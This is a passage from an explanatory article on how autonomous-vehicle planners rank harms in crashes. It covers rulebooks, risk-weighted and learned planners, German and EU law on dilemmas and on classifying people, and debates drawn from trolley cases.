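The planner chooses path 2. Many people would accept this because the cyclist gains, although the total risk rises a little. But if path 2 is unavailable, the planner ranks path 3 above path 1, even though path 3 puts the passenger in more danger and makes nobody safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Replacing the difference with the highest individual risk would remove the problem, because the sums would be 0.80, 0.70 and 1.00, and path 3 would come last.

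The deduction for responsibility also needs correcting. The team gives it the same weight as the average risk so that endangering a responsible person never lowers the total the planner minimizes. This works only if both terms are divided by the number of road users, but the published formula divides only the average. With two road users and a deduction of 90%, the two terms add up to 0.5 R₁ + 0.5 R₂ − 0.9 R₁, which falls as the responsible person's risk R₁ rises.

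The team ran the ethical planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from towns, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were dangerous situations built by hand. The team compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner exposed its own passengers to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to clearly less.

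These figures are encouraging, but they come from the planner's own risk model. In the crashes that happened in the simulation, the ethical and selfish planners caused about the same total harm to people outside the car. The team attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The other road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the test left out responsibility. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) examines the contrast between selfish and shared risk with a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users.

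### Rulebooks

The best-developed form of ranking comes from nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer then owned by the supplier Aptiv. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives every possible course of events a violation score. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. The rules forbid no path outright, so the planner always has a least bad option.

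The score has to reflect how serious a violation is. If a speed rule gives 0 below 45 km/h and 1 above it, 46 km/h and 90 km/h score the same, so a car that has to break the rule has no reason under it to limit its speed. Censi and colleagues instead multiply the time above the limit by the size of the excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, which makes the car brake even when it can no longer stop in time. This is an ethical choice as well as a technical one, because energy adds up across bodies. A heavy blow to one person could therefore outweigh or balance lighter blows to several, and whether software may add up harm to different people is one of the most disputed questions in the field.

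A rulebook is a set of such rules ranked by priority, though some rules may not be ranked against each other. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. The table adapts one of the paper's examples, in which a stationary obstacle partly blocks the lane. Avoiding a blockage ranks above the other two rules, which are not ranked against each other.

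| Path | Obstacle blocks the car (top rule) | Car crosses the lane line | Car passes too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: drive up to the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: cross the line with plenty of room | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Path B beats A because it is better on the top rule and no worse on the others. Path C also beats A because it does better on the blockage rule, which ranks above the lane rule that C violates more. The rulebook does not rank B against C, since each is worse on one rule and no higher rule makes up for it. The manufacturer may choose how to rank those two rules. If it ranks clearance above lane keeping, the car takes C, and with the opposite ranking it takes B. In nuTonomy's planning tests for a Renault Zoe, the two rankings produced these two paths.

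Censi and colleagues proved that a manufacturer can fill in missing priorities, merge rules of equal rank or add new rules at the bottom without reversing any preference set by the original rulebook. A legislature could therefore write only the top of the list, for example the Ethics Commission's order of people, highly developed animals and property, and leave the rest to industry. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation, not engineers, should set priorities concerning safety and liability.

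In one experiment, the team fed the planner false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. With a single rule against collisions, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When the team gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. A manufacturer that ranks fault first protects itself from liability but may make the crash worse for everyone involved.

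### Tests of ranked rules

NuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules in 2019. The company estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals. Work published in 2026 tests whether larger rulebooks match human judgement and run fast enough for a moving car.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 rules as formulas and sorted them into seven groups, from preventing collisions down to passenger comfort. They compared the ranking with human judgements on 92 traffic scenes, in which people had said which of two paths they preferred. The rulebook agreed with the majority in 80.9% of the pairs, close to the median individual, who agreed with the majority in about 84%.

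Some of the disagreements came from context. In one scene, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rulebook ranked swerving to keep a distance above holding course, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the situation. When the team adjusted the order of the lower groups for each scene, agreement rose to about 86%. Defining "on the correct side of the road" by the centre of the car instead of its whole outline also changed the preferred path in 69 pairs. A legislator who fixes the ranking but not the formulas therefore leaves part of the decision to whoever writes the code.

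The original rulebooks did not account for uncertainty. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule i its own measure of risk qᵢ and its own threshold γᵢ, and ranks paths by the excess max(qᵢ − γᵢ, 0). If several paths keep the risk at or below the threshold, the planner compares them on the next rule. If no path does, the planner minimises the excess.

The measure of risk can differ from rule to rule. Suppose one path carries a 1% chance of a crash with severity 100 and is otherwise harmless, while another always causes harm of severity 2. The expected severities are 1 and 2, which favours the first path. Averaging only the worst 5% of outcomes gives 20 and 2, which favours the second. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm also returns a limit on how far its chosen path can fall short of the best one, which an auditor could use. Calculating this limit requires knowing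 in advance how quickly each risk can change between similar paths, which is hard to establish in city traffic.

Some engineers give up strict ranking to save computing time, because it would require the computer to solve several optimisation problems one after another in every planning cycle. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, most of whom work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, instead put all the rules into one problem in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). They sort the rules into four tiers: safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. The penalty for breaking a rule is the square of the violation times a weight, which ranges from 100 million in the top tier to 1 in the bottom tier.

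The result is therefore a cost function that approximates a ranking. A violation of 0.001 in the safety tier adds a penalty of 100, the same as a violation of 10 in the efficiency tier, so a large gain in efficiency can still outweigh a tiny loss of safety. Only physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are absolute.

In 150 simulated scenes built from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, the planner needed a median of 28 milliseconds for each decision, well within its 100-millisecond cycle. But the slowest decision took 5.74 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 80 metres. The team then limited the calculation to about 90 milliseconds, after which the planner used the best path found so far. It reached this limit in 12% of cases. On 16 safety and traffic rules, the planner did on average as well as the recorded human drivers, though it kept to the speed limit 2.3 percentage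 points less often. It also logged how far it departed from each rule in every cycle, so an investigator could see that it had relaxed its safety distance in 2.5% of the time steps.

### Traffic law and its exceptions

Traffic rules need ranking because a careful driver sometimes has to break one, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system by Manas and Paschke that stores each traffic rule with layers of exceptions, so that software can tell a justified breach from an ordinary one. Some researchers have tried to encode the legal doctrine of necessity, which excuses a breach that prevents greater harm. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) also simulates detection, mitigating circumstances and penalties. It points out that a self-driving car has no driver who is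 liable for the decision to break a rule.

A ranking can also fail because the planner looks only a few seconds ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long lorry shortly before a no-overtaking sign. Every path the planner considers is legal until the sign comes close, and by then the car cannot return to its lane in time. The paper proposes letting the software learn from experience which situations lead to a later breach. A car that avoids such situations rarely has to choose which rule to break.

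### Rules in systems that learn to drive

To use any of these methods, engineers must be able to find where the software compares paths. If a single network learns the whole task end to end, no line of code sets the weight given to a pedestrian's injury. Engineers can then apply an explicit rule to the network's training or to its output.

Li and Okhrin limit risk during training. Their system learns by trial and error in a simulator that uses Waymo's recordings. It earns rewards for good driving but must keep a separate risk score below a limit. That score combines the average, equality and worst-injury parts of the Munich planner. Dangerous moments are rare in the recordings, so the program replays them more often. Li and Okhrin report that the system puts road users at less risk than comparison systems do, without driving any worse.

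In the software, the rule becomes a limit on the expected cost over many journeys, so it guarantees nothing about a particular crash. The rewards also rank harms. The car loses 15 points for hitting a pedestrian, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for leaving the road, even if nobody is hurt. These penalties alone don't favour leaving the road over hitting a pedestrian. That preference has to come from the separate cost, and only testing the finished network can show whether it does. The simulation also made the task easier by giving the system the true positions of everyone nearby, and the actual future movements of pedestrians and cyclists with some random error added.

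Such a test does not always favour hand-written rules. Chang and colleagues ran a conventional planner and a learned one through 200 ordinary scenarios and 27 based on Californian reports of self-driving car collisions, searching for settings in which they failed. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, the conventional planner broke at least one rule in 77% of runs and the learned one in 97%. In near-accidents, also without pedestrians or cyclists, almost every run broke some rule, but the learned planner's average violation score was lower, at 0.25 against 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. These rates include trivial breaches and come from a deliberate search for failures, so they are weak evidence of how often either planner would fail on the road.

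The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and check its output against written rules in a separate layer. An authority can read and test these rules, but Hajieghrary and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how learned planners treat individual rules. The layer can also keep a log for accident investigators, and its rules can change at a national border without retraining the network. It could also expose the hidden self-protection that worried Goodall.

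However, a checking layer needs to perceive the road independently. If it relies on the network's list of objects, it will approve a path through a pedestrian the network has missed. If it has its own perception software, the two may disagree, and someone has to decide which one prevails. A false alarm can make the car brake hard unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. Rule coverage can also be incomplete. In the Torc study, 12 of the 25 rules used to judge the driving, including stopping at stop signs, had no term of their own in the planner.

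Like any hard constraint, a layer that can only veto paths would also have to reject every path in a dilemma. A rulebook that ranked several paths proposed by the network would be more useful. The ranking would then apply in exactly the cases the Ethics Commission wrote it for, provided the network had proposed a path worth choosing.

Companies have described explicit rules mainly for conventional planners. NuTonomy wrote in 2019 that its cars planned with rulebooks, but cautioned that its products might differ from the published examples. Torc presents its planner as research outside any production system. Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance technology, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances and right of way that can serve as a checking layer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics find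 the formulas' assumptions about other road users too simple. None of these accounts explains how a network trained end to end would rank a person above a fence.

### Sensors, injuries and time

A ranking of harms has no effect if the software does not recognise a person as a person. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Chen and colleagues, American investigators found that the car had detected her about six seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. The software predicts different movements for each of these, so it never produced a stable prediction of her path or a plan to avoid her. Six seconds was enough time to stop, since a car at 60 km/h covers 100 metres in that time and can stop in less than 20 with full braking on a dry road.

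Most of the planners described here were not tested against this difficulty. The Munich team modelled only uncertainty about where other road users will go, and the simulators used by Torc and by Li and Okhrin supplied correct positions. Their results show how well a ranking works when the car detects everything around it correctly, and performance on the road can only be worse.

Estimates of injury are even cruder. A car can measure its own speed well, but it can only roughly estimate a pedestrian's weight, and it cannot predict whether her head will hit the windscreen frame or the kerb. Small errors can reverse a decision. Suppose one path has a 2% chance of a collision with a harm value of 0.30, and another has a 1% chance of a collision with a harm value of 0.50. Multiplying chance by harm gives risks of 0.6% and 0.5%, so the car takes the second path. If the true harm value there is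 0.65, the first path was safer. Information such as a person's age would improve the estimate, but the ban on weighing personal features prevents the car from using it.

Physical limits also narrow the choice. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car reaches her in 0.72 seconds without braking, enough time for seven planning cycles. A swerve at 8 m/s², near the limit of the tyres on a dry road, could move the car about two metres sideways in that time. Full braking in a straight line would reduce the impact speed to about 21 km/h. Torc's software caps sideways acceleration at 2.8 m/s², which limits the swerve to 0.7 metres. With such a cap, the car could not steer around the child into a parked van, regardless of how its rules ranked people and property.

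## Choosing between people when someone will be hurt

The property rule gives no guidance when every path the car can take will hurt a person. People then disagree about three questions, often without separating them: whether the car may take the path with fewer victims, whether it may hit someone who had no part in the danger, and whether it may favour its occupants over people outside.

Suppose a rock falls onto a mountain road just ahead of a self-driving car with four passengers. If the car brakes in its lane, it will hit the rock and all four will die. If it swerves onto the pavement, it will kill a woman waiting for a bus. Someone who wants the car to swerve may believe that four lives outweigh one, or that a car should protect its passengers. If the car had only one passenger, only the second belief would favour swerving. If the woman were instead driving towards the car in the opposite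 lane, she would be part of the traffic, and it would be harder to object to swerving on the grounds that she is a bystander.

### Rules 8 and 9

Rule 8 deals with genuine dilemmas, such as a decision between one human life and another. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) held that these decisions depend on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". Its main reason comes from German criminal law, which distinguishes whether an act was unlawful from whether the person who did it was culpable. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find him not culpable. The court makes that judgement afterwards, about one driver in special circumstances, and the Commission saw no ready way to turn it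 into a general instruction written beforehand.

A programmer could hardly claim the driver's excuse, since he works at a desk with time to think. His act would then be unlawful, as the driver's was, but without the excuse.

The Commission also worried about self-determination. In its example, a driver on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can either drive over the edge and die or keep going and risk killing them. In an ordinary car he decides about his own life, but in an automated car a programmer has made that decision for him, even if it is the ethically correct one. This argument is most persuasive for a driver alone in his own car, since a robotaxi passenger has no control in any case and the children have no say in either car. Kirchmair adds that drivers react in a fraction of a second, which is hardly comparable to a considered decision.

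Manufacturers still have to choose under Rule 8. If developers write no instruction about choosing between people, the car will still do something, probably brake in its lane, and whoever is in the lane will be hurt. The rule denies that any program for these cases can be beyond question, but it does not forbid one.

Rule 9 prohibits weighing personal features or offsetting victims against one another, but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". It also forbids those involved in creating mobility risks from sacrificing people who are not involved.

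In the case of the woman at the bus stop, this last sentence means the car must not swerve, whether it carries one passenger or four. Passengers count as involved and someone waiting on the pavement does not, but the rule leaves other cases open. A cyclist creates some risk for pedestrians, though far less than a car does, and a pedestrian who crosses against a red light may have caused the emergency.

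### The judgment on hijacked aircraft

The Commission relied for its ban on offsetting on *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) declared section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act void. The provision allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use as a weapon against people's lives. The court reasoned that passengers and crew on a hijacked aircraft cannot escape or influence what happens. A state that kills them to save others therefore treats them as mere objects of its rescue operation, which violates their right to life and their human dignity.

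The court rejected the main arguments in favour of the power:

- People who board an aircraft do not consent to being shot down if someone hijacks it. The court called this idea "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- It makes no difference that the passengers may be doomed anyway, because the constitution protects a life however little of it is left. Usually nobody could be sure that they were doomed.
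- Passengers do not become part of the weapon by being on board.
- The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may only use means that the constitution allows.

Shooting down an aircraft carrying only the attackers, however, would not have violated their dignity, because they had created the danger and could end it at any time. The court still struck down the whole provision because the federal legislature had no power to enact it. The court left open how criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. Rule 8 is similar in that the law does not authorise the killing beforehand but may excuse the person who did it.

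A statute that required cars to steer into the smaller group would resemble the authorisation that the court struck down. But Kirchmair considers the hijacking a misleading model for road traffic. Shooting down an airliner means killing innocent people deliberately and with near certainty, whereas crash software usually compares the chances of avoiding harm on different paths.

The court and Kirchmair draw opposite conclusions from uncertainty. The court saw it as a further reason not to shoot, since shooting would almost certainly kill the passengers but might not be necessary. Kirchmair thinks it makes a manoeuvre easier to justify, because the person in the car's way may well survive. Both can be right, depending on how likely the harm is. A swerve with a 5% chance of hitting someone imposes a risk on her, but one with a 95% chance comes close to what the court condemned.

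### Reducing everyone's risk in advance

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving thought that ordinary crash programming differed from the aircraft case because engineers write the software before anyone knows who will be in the car's path. It concluded that programming for the lowest number of victims could be compatible with human dignity if it "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure". Such programming would have been in the interest even of the people it later harms, before anyone could identify them. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk of infection but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

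Whether the condition holds depends on who ends up in which position. Suppose that ten times a year, in a city of a million people, a car cannot stop before hitting five people but could steer into one person instead. The table uses invented numbers to show the annual risk of death under two ways of programming the cars.

| Who faces the danger | Cars hold their course | Cars steer into the single person |
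|---|---|---|
| All residents, each equally likely to be in any position | 50 in a million | 10 in a million |
| If half the residents always travel in groups: their risk | 100 in a million | 0 |
| If the other half always travel alone: their risk | 0 | 20 in a million |

If all residents are equally exposed, everybody's risk falls by the same amount, which meets the Commission's condition. If half of them always travel alone, deaths still fall from 50 to 10, but those residents are worse off and have no reason to agree. Cyclists, who often ride alone, might be such a group. A regulator would need data on who gets into these emergencies before relying on the argument.

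The phrase "in equal measure" is stricter than the argument requires, because it would be enough that nobody's risk rises. If one person's risk falls by half and another's by a tenth, both still gain. Vaccination also benefits people unequally.

The Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an emergency. It considered any killing or serious injury by a driving system wrong "without exception", and held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others.

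These positions are hard to combine in software. A human driver might support a general policy of minimising deaths and still refuse to carry it out when he sees the person on the pavement. A driving system makes no separate decision in the emergency, because its general programming steers the car. If the software minimises the number of victims, the car will hit one person to spare five whenever that case occurs. The comparison with vaccination also becomes weaker, since the car has located the person it steers into, whereas nobody aims a vaccine's side effects at a particular person.

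One way to reconcile the two is to read "general programming" as covering only measures such as lower speeds, longer gaps and earlier braking, which reduce injuries without choosing who is hurt. But the commentary expressly includes the "lowest possible number of persons injured or killed". Another is to let the software count people when harm is merely possible, but not when death is nearly certain. Someone would then have to set a threshold. If it were 90%, a car could steer towards a person it had an 89% chance of killing, but not towards one it had a 91% chance of killing.

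The Commission answered by separating wrongness from liability. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise the risk. However, a car that steers into one person to spare five is doing what its developers intended, whereas the airbag has malfunctioned. Kirchmair concludes that the members could not agree on a consistent explanation of rule 9, and the text supports his conclusion.

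### When several people are already in danger

The Commission wrote that if several lives are already under immediate threat and all that matters is saving as many innocent people as possible, it "would appear reasonable" to require the course that would kill the fewest people. But it acknowledged that its members had not agreed on every aspect of this, and it recommended further study.

The easiest case of this kind is a car that is about to hit three people on a crossing and can steer so that it hits only one of them. Steering saves two people and leaves nobody worse off. It is difficult to see what a ban on offsetting would protect here, since the person who is hit was already in the car's path.

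The exception is harder to apply when a car is skidding towards a junction and might hit either a group of three or a man standing a few metres away. It would allow the car to steer towards the man only if he, like the three, is "already threatened". Otherwise, steering towards him brings a new person into danger, and the ban applies. The car's planning software has no such category. It might estimate that each of the three has a 70% chance of being hit and the man 20%, but the Commission did not say how high that chance must be for a person to count as threatened. Depending on the threshold, the exception could cover very little or most of what the ban forbids.

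### Whether the law should decide

Kirchmair objects that Germany's 2021 act adopted the ban on weighing personal characteristics but contains neither a ban on offsetting victims nor a duty to protect as many people as possible. The June 2022 decree that sets out the act's technical details does not settle either point. He suspects that the controversy within the Commission deterred legislators. He finds their caution understandable given German history and the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, but it leaves the decision to manufacturers.

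Kirchmair bases his case for legislation on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which restricts killing by the state and obliges it to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers it knows about, including those of road traffic. He argues that the state is involved whatever policy on dilemmas it adopts. If it forbids software to favour the larger group, it lets more people die than necessary. If it requires software to favour the larger group, it is responsible for the deaths in the smaller one. If it makes no rule, it leaves the decision to companies, which he thinks have no right to make it.

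He considers a car that is heading for five people and could hit one other person instead. Staying on course kills five, steering away kills one, and choosing at random with equal odds kills three on average. He cautiously concludes that the duty to protect life may favour saving the larger group, even when the smaller one will almost certainly die. He also compares road users to people behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", who choose rules without knowing their own position. Because road users would not know which group they would be in, they would prefer cars to spare the larger one. The Commission makes the same argument about advance risk but, unlike him, refuses to apply it in emergencies. People who usually travel alone could object to his argument as they could to the Commission's.

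Some of his supporting points are weaker. He notes that the law takes numbers into account, since it punishes genocide differently from murder. But punishing someone more severely for killing many people does not imply that anyone may kill one person to save many.

The Convention does not settle the issue either. It permits lethal force for purposes such as defending someone against unlawful violence, and Kirchmair concedes that these do not fit traffic dilemmas. He draws some support from the *Finogenov* case, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had not violated the right to life by using gas to end the hostage-taking in a Moscow theatre. The gas endangered the hostages, but they had a real chance of survival. He points out that it was also meant to save them, whereas a person hit by a swerving car gains nothing from the swerve. He thinks Article 2 arguably neither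 prohibits nor prescribes software that minimises deaths, and that only a ruling by the court could clarify this.

In Germany, the duty to protect life does not by itself justify sacrificing some people to save others. The Constitutional Court accepted that duty in the aircraft case but still struck down the power to shoot the aircraft down. Most German legal scholars read human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives against each other, and in Austria the lawyer Iris Eisenberger likewise rejects an algorithm that selects the option with the fewest deaths. Kirchmair's argument is therefore stronger in countries whose constitutions do not make dignity an explicit and absolute guarantee. Public opinion also supports it, since most people in surveys such as the Moral Machine experiment wanted cars to save the larger group, though he warns against deriving law from surveys alone.

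Others maintain that nobody can fix these choices in advance. Rule 8 was based on this view, and an expert group appointed by the European Commission took a similar view in 2020. According to Kirchmair, the group declined to offer a concrete solution for every dilemma, partly because a car that normally minimises risk might have difficulty switching to a special procedure for dilemmas, and it called for public involvement.

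This is a good argument against a long catalogue of cases, but a less convincing one against a single sentence stating whether software may count the people on each path. Although that sentence would not resolve every case, manufacturers must already decide this point, and each can now do so privately.

### Passengers and people outside the car

In October 2016, shortly after the Ethics Commission first met, Christoph von Hugo told the magazine *Car and Driver* at the Paris motor show that self-driving cars should "save the one in the car." Von Hugo managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that future Mercedes cars would save their occupants even if that meant sacrificing pedestrians.

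Daimler, the parent company, soon issued a correction, which Jalopnik printed in full in *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. Daimler said that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo, that the company had never decided in favour of occupants, and that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. It added that choosing one person over another was illegal in Germany, and that the company would follow the law and what society found acceptable.

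The claim that von Hugo was misquoted is doubtful. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* attributed almost the same words to him, with a slight difference in phrasing that suggests a separate transcript, and *Car and Driver* told Jalopnik that nobody had notified it of an error. The quotation may still have lacked context. Von Hugo's remark began with a condition, "if you know you can save at least one person", and the outcome is easier to predict for belted passengers than for a pedestrian who may jump aside. On that reading, he was recommending the more certain rescue, not ranking passengers above pedestrians, though such a policy would still regularly favour the people inside.

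In response, the German decree of 2022 included what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule". If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other road users or uninvolved third parties, it must not put protecting its occupants above protecting those people.

The European Commission put a similar provision into Annex II of its 2022 regulation. The protection of human life outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside". The system must also minimise risks to occupants and other road users, and its strategy for avoiding collisions "should" take the vulnerability of road users into account. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 but left Annex II unchanged.

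"Not subordinated" sets a minimum weight for people outside the car relative to passengers. Software complies if it gives every person a weight of 1, or if it gives pedestrians 1.5 and passengers 1. It breaks the rule only if it gives passengers a higher weight than people outside. No equivalent rule stops software from ranking passengers lower, although the duty to minimise risks also covers them.

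A collision is far more violent for a pedestrian than for the people in the car, so weighting everyone equally does not produce equal outcomes. A planner that does this will often accept a considerable risk of a minor collision for its belted passengers to spare someone on foot. But if a car with four passengers can only avoid a deadly crash by hitting one pedestrian, equal weights favour the passengers. The Ethics Commission's rule on uninvolved people prohibits this, but the EU text does not clearly do so, because the software gives each life the same weight.

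The Ethics Commission considered a duty to sacrifice one's own life incompatible with human dignity, so protecting oneself is not automatically less important than protecting innocent people. But it also said that people involved in mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not. Together, these principles seem to rule out both options for a car that must either drive off a cliff or hit a pedestrian. They can be reconciled if "sacrifice" means steering into someone who was safe. The outcome would then depend on which way the car was already heading, because it could brake in its lane even if that killed a pedestrian standing there, but it could not swerve into someone on the pavement to save its passenger.

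### Trolley cases and real traffic

Critics object that such examples come from a different debate. The best-known version is by the philosopher Philippa Foot, who in 1967 imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer onto a track with one man instead of five. She was examining the ethics of abortion and wanted to show that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander who can switch the tracks. She asked why he may divert the tram when nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop it, a puzzle known as the "trolley problem". Foot and Thomson took the right answer in each case as given and looked for a principle to explain it, so their examples were not meant to establish what a machine should do.

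German criminal lawyers had devised similar cases earlier. In 1915 Josef Kohler described a motorist who can no longer stop and will kill someone whichever way he steers. In 1951 Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon from a passenger train and kills three workers. Both lawyers considered whether the person deserved punishment and thought he did not. Kirchmair criticises the Ethics Commission for treating these cases as the trolley problem, because excusing an individual afterwards differs from writing a rule for every car.

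Trolley cases also have exactly two options, and everyone on the chosen track is certain to die. A driving system chooses among many paths with uncertain outcomes, and most of the time it distributes small risks, for example when it decides how much room to leave a cyclist.

Small risks add up across a fleet. Suppose cars overtake cyclists a billion times a year with a lorry approaching. Suppose also that moving 20 centimetres further from the cyclist lowers the chance of hitting her by one in 100 million but raises the chance of hitting the lorry by one in 200 million. The extra distance would prevent ten collisions with cyclists a year and cause five with lorries. Whoever chose that distance has decided how to divide the danger between cyclists and passengers, even though nobody selected a victim.

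The reply works better for some of the questions in trolley cases than for others. Engineers still have to decide whether the number of people at risk matters and whether passengers come first, however small the risks are. The ban on sacrificing a bystander matters when one person is very likely to die, but it is much less relevant to ordinary overtaking, because all road users impose slight risks on each other.

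There is little documentation of how often this happens. Von Hugo told *Car and Driver* that such dilemmas would occur much less often than people believed, because 99% of his engineers' work went into avoiding them. This was a manufacturer's forecast, but it has some support from physics, since a car can rarely swerve far enough just before an impact to hit a different person. Kirchmair replies that with millions of cars on the road, even extraordinary situations will occur. If a dilemma arose once every ten billion kilometres, a fleet driving 700 billion kilometres a year would face 70 a year.

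Crash counts cannot show how often self-driving cars have to choose between people. According to Kirchmair, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had received 486 reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles by 1 July 2022. That figure is more than four years old and does not separate collisions that involved such a choice from the rest. To identify a dilemma, an investigator must know what else the car could have done. The EU regulation requires driving systems to record when an emergency manoeuvre begins and when a collision occurs, with the reason, time, place and software version, but its list of data does not include the paths that the planner rejected.

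## The ban on classifying people

Even when either path would hurt the same number of people, someone may want the car to consider who they are. In *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy*, Wilk (2019) retells philosopher Patrick Lin's case of a car that must swerve left into an eight-year-old girl or right into an 80-year-old grandmother. Wilk asks what the car should do if the law forbids age discrimination.

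German law forbids driverless vehicles from classifying people by personal characteristics such as age. It provides no alternative criterion, so the software has to decide whom to put at risk on some other basis, such as the speed of the impact. If nothing else differs, it can only choose at random or follow an arbitrary rule such as "always left".

### Recognising, taking care and choosing

A ban on classifying people could stop a driving system from recognising that someone is a child, from driving more carefully around children, or from using age to decide whom to hit. Dobrindt's wording covers all three, because he wanted no classification of people by size, age or the like, and software that is not allowed to identify children cannot drive more carefully around them. He presumably meant to ban only the use of such traits to choose a victim, since his other two rules were about crashes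 and who pays for them.

The Ethics Commission narrowed the ban to unavoidable accidents. Rule 9 forbids "any distinction based on personal features" in such accidents and names age, gender and physical or mental constitution. A Bundestag paper also summarises it as a rule for situations in which injury to people cannot be ruled out. Elsewhere in its report, BMVI expects "an ever better differentiation of road users" to make roads safer.

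The 2021 act is narrower still. Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, prohibits the system from applying any further weighting by personal characteristics when it faces an unavoidable choice between endangering one human life and endangering another. The clause does not mention injuries that aren't life-threatening, so software choosing which of two people would suffer a broken leg could in theory consider their ages. The rules for Level 3 cars contain no such clause.

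| What the software does | Dobrindt (2016) | Rule 9 (2017) | 2021 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises a child | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Slows down because of the child | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Uses age to choose whom to injure slightly | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Uses age to choose whose life to endanger | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

German law requires cars to take age into account in ordinary traffic. The Road Traffic Regulations (StVO) require drivers to rule out any danger to children, older people and people who need help, especially by slowing down and being ready to brake. Section 1e(2) requires driverless vehicles to obey the traffic rules written for drivers. A car that followed Dobrindt's wording literally would therefore break the law, for example when passing a school.

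The European Commission's expert group gives similar advice. Romanova (2024), in *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, quotes the group as saying that automated vehicles should "adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users", so that these people do not have to adapt to new dangers.

A car can also avoid having to choose a victim by slowing down early. A car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop for a child who steps out 10 metres ahead. If it had slowed to 30 km/h when it detected the child on the pavement, it could have stopped in less than five metres.

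Whether a car can recognise children depends on which object classes its developers choose. Chan and colleagues describe the number of classes as a design parameter that developers fix before they build the dataset. Cityscapes, the collection of street images used in their survey, has classes for persons and riders but none for children.

### Where a personal feature enters the calculation

A planner can add up w × p × s over all the people it might hit, where p is the probability of hitting a person, s is the severity of the likely injury, and w is how much that person's harm counts. Age could affect any of the three. Children run into the road more often than adults, which changes p. Older people's bones break more easily, which changes s. Age would change w only for someone who thinks that a child's life matters more than an adult's.

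The ban plainly covers w. It can hardly cover p, because a car must be allowed to expect a child to behave like a child if it is to drive carefully around one. It is much less clear whether the ban covers s.

Caution towards one person can also shift risk to another. Suppose a car passes between a child on the right and an adult cyclist on the left. Moving 30 centimetres to the left lowers the chance of hitting the child from 4 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million, and raises the chance of hitting the cyclist from 1 in 10 million to 2 in 10 million. The total risk falls from 5 in 10 million to 3 in 10 million, so the car should move over even if both people count equally.

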